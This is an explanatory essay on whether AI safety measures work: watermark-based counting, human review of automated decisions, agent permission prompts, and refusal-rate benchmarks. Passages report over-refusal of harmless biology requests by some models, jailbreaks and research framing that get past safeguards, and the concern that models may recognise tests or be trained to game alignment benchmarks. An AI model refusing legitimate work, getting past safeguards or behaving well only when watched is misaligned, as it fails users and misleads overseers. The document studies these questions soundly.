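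OpenAI's launch might nevertheless allow a natural experiment. The company planned to watermark ChatGPT's text by default in the EU, but not elsewhere. Researchers could compare the amount of AI-written coursework in EU countries and their neighbours before and after the change, using a detector that doesn't rely on the watermark. They would need to find out whether students knew about the watermark and whether schools were checking for it, because there is no reason to expect an effect without both. Any effect would also be harder to detect because text from Claude and Gemini carries a watermark outside the EU too.

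### Counting AI content

Watermarks may be more useful for measuring how much content AI produces than for catching individuals. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater for a disease, which shows how far it has spread without diagnosing anyone. A music streaming service could estimate how much of its catalogue is AI-made, and a university could do the same for its students' essays. If the university found that AI wrote a large share, it might change how it assesses students instead of punishing them one by one.

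False alarms do much less damage here, because an analyst who knows how often they happen can subtract them. In the example of a million texts, the detector flagged 9.9%. The estimated share of marked texts is

> (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of marked texts caught − false-alarm rate)

which gives (9.9 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) = 10%, the correct answer, even though one flag in eleven was wrong. The formula works for a weak detector too. If the detector caught only 39% of marked texts, it would flag 4.8% of the total, and the estimate would again be 10%.

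Estimating the share of marked texts depends on knowing what proportion of them the detector catches in practice. Suppose 10% of texts were marked and the analyst assumes the detector catches 90% of those, but it catches only 60% because people have edited their texts. The detector would flag 6.9% of all texts, and the analyst would estimate the marked share at 6.6%. The estimate would also miss AI content that was never marked. Susser and colleagues expect fewer people to remove marks if nobody uses them to punish individuals. A university that wanted a reliable count might therefore have to promise students not to act on any single result.

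Watermarks can have uses other than deterrence. Platforms can use them to decide which posts to label. Developers may want to use them to keep AI-made material out of their training data because, as Rijsbosch and colleagues note, it can make new models worse. In these cases most people have little reason to hide where the content came from, so a mark that a determined person could remove may still survive often enough to be useful.

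## Does a human reviewer catch the system's mistakes?

When a school asks a teacher to look into a watermark flag before punishing a student, it relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Hospitals, courts and software companies do the same with other systems, and organisations often respond to worries about AI by saying that a human makes the final decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is reviewing the output.

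### Human oversight in law

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that involve no human. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Another 14 emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses an algorithm in a high-impact case.

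The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, because an official could satisfy a weaker rule by approving everything. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information for themselves.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include some that identify people from biometric features such as their faces. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Two qualified people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for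 policing and border control.

The article doesn't specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also describes an uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. A provider can explain the problem in a manual, but the reviewer's employer decides how many cases the reviewer must handle each day.

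An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers can correct a system's errors, but they can also overrule it when it is right:

> errors after review = system errors the reviewer misses + right decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns

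Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong (these numbers are invented). A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 20, and wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 right decisions, which adds 19. The number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to 39. If the reviewer wrongly overturned 4%, it would rise to 58, and the claimants would have been better off without the review.

As with warnings, the more accurate the system is, the more errors a reviewer adds for each one they fix. If the system made only 10 errors, the first reviewer would leave 4 of them uncorrected and add about 20 new ones.

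Reviewers have a better chance of catching a mistake if they know something the system doesn't. A caseworker who has met a claimant may know that the income on file is out of date, while someone who sees only the file has to read it better than the system did. Reviewers also need enough time to look, the authority to overrule the system and a reason to do so. If they have to justify every disagreement in writing but not agreement, they will be tempted to agree even when they have doubts.

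Green argues that oversight policies assume people have abilities they mostly haven't shown. In experiments, people struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, so they follow bad advice and reject good advice. Green thinks the policies may even do harm, because a nominal reviewer makes a faulty system seem acceptable and gives the vendor and the agency someone else to blame.

Some of the evidence comes from public officials at work. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

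The judges' overrides are hard to classify as right or wrong, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge may know facts that the risk score leaves out, though that is a less convincing explanation for the racial difference. Green also cites a more favourable case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse.

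### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the human alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

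The right comparison depends on the alternative. If a hospital is deciding whether to give its doctors an AI system, the alternative is doctors working without one, and the first result is encouraging. When a law adds a human reviewer to an automated decision, the AI would otherwise act alone, so the reviewer is useful only if the reviewer and the AI together make fewer harmful errors than the AI would by itself.

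The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

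The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), which is what most reviewers do. They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but the interval included zero (−0.09 to 0.48), so the gain is uncertain.

Results varied widely between experiments, and all the tasks were ones that a person and an AI could each do alone. The experiments are also old by AI standards. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so there are probably now more tasks where the AI is better than the person and a reviewer tends to make the results worse. Later trials with doctors are consistent with this. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three, by Goh, Everett and their colleagues, in which doctors working with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone.

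### Doctors and wrong advice

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. The doctors missed two thirds of them on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, participants sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Ninety percent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

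Clinicians in practice seem less eager to use such drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of them. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so the low rate doesn't show that they checked the drafts carefully.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If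 the whole gap came from the three cases with bad advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some.

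When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time when the doctor could see it and 38.8% when it was hidden. So roughly two thirds of the apparent deference could have been coincidence, and the difference was not statistically significant. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

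*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to apply the formula. In the study, 46 doctors answered exam-style questions about skin conditions on their own, then could change their answers after seeing one with citations from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The doctors did less well as reviewers of CORA. The reported counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 that it got right. They made 128 errors in total, compared with 92 if they had always accepted CORA's answer. The questions came with no patient to examine, so the doctors had little chance to get information that CORA lacked.

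### Where review worked

Human review has done much better in some medical work. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can compare the note with what the patient said, and a garbled word often looks wrong on the page. Omissions are harder to catch because they leave no visible error.

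*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a similar result from a smaller study. One AI-drafted discharge note contained a false statement that the patient had received a splint and a dressing. Five of the six doctors deleted it, while the least experienced left it in. This was the only invented statement in the 50 drafts the researchers audited, so the result is encouraging but rests on a single error.

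*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, so most of the AI's errors did not mislead the pathologists.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) is less reassuring. Pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice, and in 29 they corrected a wrong one because of correct advice. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

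### Approving what an AI agent does

People who use AI coding agents often have to approve the agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. A careful user will also approve nearly all requests if nearly all the commands are safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

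Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which the agent would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so people seem to stop reading as the requests pile up.

The company published these results to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own, and developers with their own code at risk might pay more attention. However, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told the software not to ask again about a type of command.

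The automated check blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught six that it let through, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943.

Users behaved quite differently when the agent showed them a plan for the whole task, and they rejected 39% of the plans. A plan comes up once rather than dozens of times, and users know better than the agent what they want. Some rejections were presumably about taste rather than safety, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. It does suggest that users read plans more closely than commands. A company could use this by asking for approval less often and at points where the user has something to contribute.

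### Checking a chatbot against the web

Ordinary chatbot users also review the system's answers, and they can use a search engine to get information from outside the conversation. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied how 199 people used this option. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could click a button to search the web, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

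Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to how often people checked.

Visiting more websites did not predict better accuracy, while consulting other AI sources did. Web searches should be more useful for typical factual questions, because Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which websites disagree. The chatbot's wrong answer was usually the most common misleading one in the search results, so a participant who searched could easily find a page that confirmed the error.

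The advantage of consulting other AI sources is also uncertain, because Yazan and colleagues didn't assign anyone to use them. People who used more of these sources overall were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used more than usual. People who consult several AI systems may therefore be more accurate for other reasons.

A warmer tone also made participants more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. Half of them, chosen at random, used a version that called each question "amazing" and added emojis. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided what to trust.

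### Explanations, delays and training

The evidence on whether explaining the AI's reasoning helps reviewers tell when it is wrong is disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

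Links to sources did better than explanations in the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, but they can also mislead. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had started with the right answer resisted CORA's wrong one in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of its citations supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. Doctors also accepted correct advice more often when a citation seemed to support it (77% of cases) than when none did (34%).

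These groups are small, and the doctors rated the citations themselves. Some may have rated CORA's sources generously because they already found its answer convincing, although Chanda and colleagues told them to rate the two separately. Randomly assigning good and bad citations would show whether the doctors' view of the citations or of the answer came first.

None of these studies compared reviewers who had to wait before approving something with reviewers who didn't. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested time pressure, which is roughly the opposite of a compulsory wait. Pathologists under time pressure gave up correct judgements no more often than the others, at about 7%, but their errors were larger. More time might therefore make mistakes less serious without making them rarer, though reviewers who are forced to wait could just as well spend the time doing nothing.

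An employer could also have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using the AI did better than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. In Chanda's study, doctors always answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's.

Training doesn't solve the problem by itself. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of it, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and bad advice still lowered their scores. The training may have prevented some of the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A warning alone may help people notice mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of those told that the AI made errors reported detecting some, compared with 81.6% of those not told.

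Professional experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting a system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, just as reviewers have reason to trust a reliable system in daily use.

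### Responsibility and appeal

People may want a human reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official to listen to their circumstances and answer for the decision. Green accepts much of this, noting that rigid rules work badly in unusual cases and that some decisions require ethical judgement. Accuracy scores measure this value poorly, because researchers who calculate them must assume that each case has a right answer they already know.

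Appeals may also find errors better than routine checks do. A person who appeals can supply facts the system never had and gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the original decision. The reviewer sees only disputed cases instead of a long run of correct ones. Green discusses 19 policies on fully automated decisions, and 12 of them include a right to have a human reconsider the result. But appeals help only people who know about them and have the means to use them, and someone may go without income while waiting.

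Holding a reviewer responsible for a mistake is fair only if the reviewer could realistically have prevented it. A reviewer who gets a few seconds per case, or needs a manager's permission to disagree, has very little control over the outcome. Blaming that reviewer also gives the people who bought the system less reason to fix it.

Green would shift responsibility from the reviewer to the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. This would prevent the agency from using a reviewer as an excuse for a bad system. It could also delay good systems, leaving people subject to officials' mistakes in the meantime. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than officials do.

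## Do better scores on safety tests mean less harm?

If an agency had to justify an AI system in writing, as Green proposes, it would probably start with the developer's safety tests. Many of these are benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts with a rule for grading the answers, so that people can compare models. A common result is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model with a higher refusal rate does not necessarily do less harm.

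### How testers arrive at a refusal rate

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark called AIR 2024, which draws its list of risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. An AI model wrote most of the prompts, and people reviewed them. Another model, GPT-4o, scores each answer 0 if the tested model went along with a harmful request, 0.5 if the answer is ambiguous and 1 if the model refused. The refusal rate is the percentage of answers that score 1.

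The result depends on details that readers of the score rarely see. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested five models on part of a biology benchmark, using four alternative versions of the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. Refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three. A company that builds a product on one of those three models, with its own instruction, could get a very different refusal rate from the published one.

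Testers also usually access models through the developers' programming interfaces. According to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), this can leave out parts of the product that people use, such as web search.

### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for risks the designers had defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). Another 33 searched for new examples of familiar risks, and two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. It makes sense to check for known risks first, but passing those tests gives no evidence about other risks. The review also found that 68% of the benchmarks relied on single questions and answers, which can't detect harms that build up over months, such as dependence on a companion chatbot.

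The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. On such a test, a rude joke and a workable plan for a bomb each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues object to calling these shares probabilities of unsafe behaviour. A failure rate of 5% means that the model failed 5% of the prompts chosen for the test, and the requests it gets from the public may be quite different. Even if the prompts were a perfect random sample of real requests, a test could miss rare failures. A model that passes all 1,000 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If it received a million requests of the same kind, it might fail on as many as 3,000 of them.

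### Refusing more and doing more harm

To get from a refusal rate to harm, a tester would have to do this calculation for each kind of request and add up the results:

> harm = number of requests × share answered × average harm that an answer adds

Suppose a benchmark has 90 prompts asking for something mildly harmful, such as an insulting poem, and 10 asking for help with a bomb. Model A refuses all 90 mild requests and 5 of the 10 bomb requests, so it scores 95%. Model B refuses 72 of the mild requests and all 10 bomb requests, so it scores 82%.

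Suppose two models each get 10,000 mild requests and 100 serious ones over a year. Answering a mild request does 1 unit of harm, and answering a serious one does 1,000 on average. Model A answers 50 serious requests and no mild ones, which does 50,000 units of harm. Model B answers 2,000 mild requests and no serious ones, which does 2,000 units. Model A scores better because it answers fewer requests, but it does 25 times as much harm.

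Which model does more harm also depends on how often people make each kind of request. If each model got a million mild requests and 10 serious ones, Model A would do 5,000 units of harm and Model B 200,000, but their benchmark scores would still be 95% and 82%.

Yu and colleagues recommend weighting test results by how common each kind of request is in real use. In their illustration, systems with similar scores differed about tenfold in implied risk. The last term in the formula is harder to estimate, because it should include only the harm that the answer adds. In the laboratory trial in Boston, novices with models did no better at the core tasks than novices without them, which shows that the added harm can be far from what a biology benchmark suggests.

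### Refusing the right requests

RefusalBench tests whether models can tell risky biology from harmless biology. Its 141 prompts come in groups of three that set the same protein-design task for different targets. One target is a harmless human protein, another is a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third is either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated microbes. Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models available in May 2026. AI judges from other companies then sorted the answers into refusals, partial help and full help.

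They also made 15 openly harmful requests, which any well-designed model should refuse. The table shows the refusal rates of six of the models.

| Model | All 141 prompts | Harmless target | Highest-risk target | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
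| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of all 19 models, but only because it refused nearly everything. Weidener and colleagues prefer a measure called Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate for the highest-risk targets minus the rate for harmless ones. Kimi scores 0.04. Grok 4.20, which ranked seventh by refusal rate, scores highest at 0.79.

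This is a better measure than the refusal rate, but it counts every refusal of a highest-risk prompt as correct, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview helped with most of these prompts and refused nearly all the openly harmful requests, which some biologists would consider ideal. Which model is best therefore depends on what a model ought to refuse. If the openly harmful requests replace the highest-risk ones in the calculation, Gemini's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, while GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06.

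A refusal rate also doesn't show how often a model gives partial help. For the highest-risk targets, 64% of Gemini's answers helped with the task but left out something substantial or added explicit caveats. Nine of the 18 leading models gave partial help with at least a tenth of these prompts and refused fewer than half. Whether a partial answer is safe depends on what it leaves out, which the categories don't record.

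### How much help an answer gives

*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports the results of almost 2,500 prompts, drawn from real terrorist uses of AI, on 27 models. The organisation graded answers partly by how useful they would be to an attacker. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and around a third of all answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The remaining answers, roughly one in ten, were neither full refusals nor much use to an attacker, but they would count as failures in a refusal rate.

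In another 15% of cases, the model began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" could easily count these answers as refusals. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. Describing the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

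The organisation concludes that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating" and that it matters more how harmful the models' help is. The argument is sound, but nobody tried to carry out a plan with that help. "Usable" is therefore a judgement about the text of an answer, and the benchmark doesn't measure the effect on what an attacker can do.

Its ranking also differs from the one in RefusalBench. The Chinese developer MiniMax ranked near the top on terrorism, but its M2.7 model refused only 8.5% of the RefusalBench prompts. The tests may have used different versions of the model, and a model can reasonably refuse terrorists and help biologists. Still, a buyer's impression of MiniMax would depend heavily on which result they saw.

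### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked with Redwood Research, MIT and the research programme MATS on a way to connect tests of safeguards to harm. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a hypothetical developer's *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

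Testers first attack the safeguards and estimate how much effort a malicious user would need to get past them. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so they can test them separately and combine the results. The developer then puts the estimate into an "uplift model", along with evidence about what the AI system can do and who might misuse it. The model estimates how much the extra effort would deter real attackers, and how much risk remains.

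Measuring how much effort it takes to get past safeguards is better than counting refusals, because it accounts for people who keep trying. But the accuracy of the resulting risk estimate depends on the assumptions about those people. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, and the AI system's help would raise each one's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Without safeguards, the system would add two successful attacks on average. Testers find that getting past the safeguards takes three weeks, and the developer assumes that 70 of the 100 people would give up before then. The remaining 30 would add 0.6 attacks. If only 40 gave up, the remaining 60 would add 1.2 attacks, twice as many, even though the test result was the same.

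Other assumptions matter too. The testers must be about as skilled as the attackers, or the developer must correct for the difference. The combined estimate must also allow for safeguards that fail together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that each kind of misuse test relies on assumptions about the attacker, which limit what its results can show.

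AISI expects attackers to find new methods and grow in number after a system's release. Its example safety case therefore includes continued testing or a reward scheme for reporting jailbreaks, so that the developer can strengthen the safeguards if the estimated risk becomes too high. This step is essential because a single jailbreak posted online could reduce three weeks of work to a few minutes. A developer that writes a safety case has to state its assumptions, which other people can then challenge, although the uncertainty about attackers remains.

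### Safe because of safeguards, or because of weakness?

A model can do well on a safety test because it isn't capable of doing much harm. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should therefore test models both before and after adding safeguards. Its examples come from four models that are now old. Two of them, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. But o1 got 70–75% of a set of related knowledge questions right, compared with 45% for Gemini. If someone got past the safeguards, o1 would probably have been the more dangerous of the two, which the compliance rates alone don't show.

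Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which reviews much newer models, raises the same distinction. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would score well without being safe.

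*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

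The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's review.

The reason for the low risk matters. If good safeguards were keeping it low, they might also do so in the next model, but limited capability offers no such protection because models keep getting more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more internal data, suggests how quickly the margin can shrink. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

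### Comparing scores with recorded harm

A direct test of the belief would check whether models with better scores cause less harm. Yu and colleagues found that few benchmarks try to link their scores to outcomes outside the test. One exception they name is MEDFAIR, which relates measures of fairness in medical AI to established measures of clinical performance.

Without such a link, even a perfect score can be a poor guide to harm. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines filters that rate an AI agent's actions by how closely its text resembles known dangerous text. It calculates how well or badly a filter with a perfect score on resemblance could predict the agent's behaviour. Suppose a filter correctly picks out the 20 of an agent's 100 messages that look dangerous. The 10 messages that lead to harm could all be among those 20, or they could all be among the other 80. To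 find out, researchers need to measure both resemblance and harm for the same messages.

Grading can also create a false link. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the model that graded the answers had also helped write or guide some of the attacks, so the grades were not fully independent of the attacks. According to the paper, a low score does not guarantee safety, and a high score is not evidence that harm occurred.

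Tech Against Terrorism has some of the data needed to compare test scores with harm, because it also tracks incidents. It has recorded more than 30 publicly known cases of terrorism, extremist violence or mass killing in which someone got practical help from AI. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, though those deaths might have happened without the AI's help. The average is only about three cases per tool, so chance could easily hide or create a correlation with test scores.

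Researchers would also need to know how many people use each model. If a model with 100 million users appears in ten incidents and a model with one million users appears in one, the second has ten times as many incidents per user. Incidents are also easier to trace to companies that keep records and cooperate with investigators than to an open model on somebody's own computer. Following a single product through an update that changes its score might be more informative, because its users and record-keeping would stay much the same.

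### What tests do well

The best argument for benchmarks is that a developer can easily run them on every new version of a model to find out whether something has changed for the worse. No developer could repeat the Boston laboratory trial that often.

RefusalBench detected a change of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave almost identical results, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of requests about harmless proteins, up from 33.3%. The earlier versions had already refused every request about the highest-risk targets, so Opus 4.7 could not improve there. Weidener and colleagues tried each prompt five times and went by the majority result. They counted 23 new refusals, 21 of them for harmless targets, and no changes in the other direction. A biologist who received one of these refusals could not have known that it was part of a general change. The test could not show whether the model or a filter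 around it was responsible, but the results gave the company good reason to investigate.

A stable set of prompts also helps testers isolate a cause. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests a system on plain prompts, then on the same prompts rewritten to defeat its safeguards. The difference in scores shows how much protection the system loses under attack, and this loss can vary greatly between systems with similar scores on the plain prompts. The paper also advises looking at a system's capabilities alongside its scores, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

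Bad results are often easier to interpret than good ones. If a model gives usable bomb-making advice in reply to a simple question, its safeguards have failed in at least that case. A good result may mean only that the testers didn't find the right question, or that the developer trained the model to pass the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

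Benchmark designers can make this easier to detect by keeping some prompts secret. RefusalBench publishes its 141 main prompts, which lets other people repeat the test but also lets developers train on them. It withholds its 15 openly harmful prompts for safety reasons. If a model improved on a benchmark's public prompts but not on secret prompts of the same kind, that would strongly suggest that the developer had improved the score and not the model's behaviour.

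## Why do these beliefs go untested, and how could they be tested?

AI safety researchers run many more benchmarks than studies of people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, 93.8% relied on automated metrics such as benchmark scores. Only 1.1% studied people, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% included an audit. Papers on AI ethics studied people about ten times as often.

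These figures probably overstate the neglect. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The sample also leaves out the journals where psychologists and doctors publish trials of warnings and human review. But it does cover the conferences that publish most of the peer-reviewed technical work on safety, and studies of people are rare there.

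These beliefs go untested partly because running a benchmark is easier than measuring harm. A researcher can run a benchmark overnight, without recruiting anybody or asking an ethics committee. Most of the difficulties in measuring harm have at least a partial solution.

### Rare harms

Suppose a harm strikes 1 in 100,000 users a year, and a developer hopes that a new safety measure will halve it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real, and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no effect. The number of people they need is roughly

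> people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the risk without the measure and p₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Here p₁ is 0.00001 and p₂ is 0.000005, so the part in square brackets divided by the squared difference is about 600,000. Multiplying by 7.84 gives about 4.7 million people per group, or 9.4 million in total, whom the researchers must follow for a year. Even then they would expect only about 47 harms in one group and 24 in the other.

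The table shows how the number changes with the risk and with the size of the effect.

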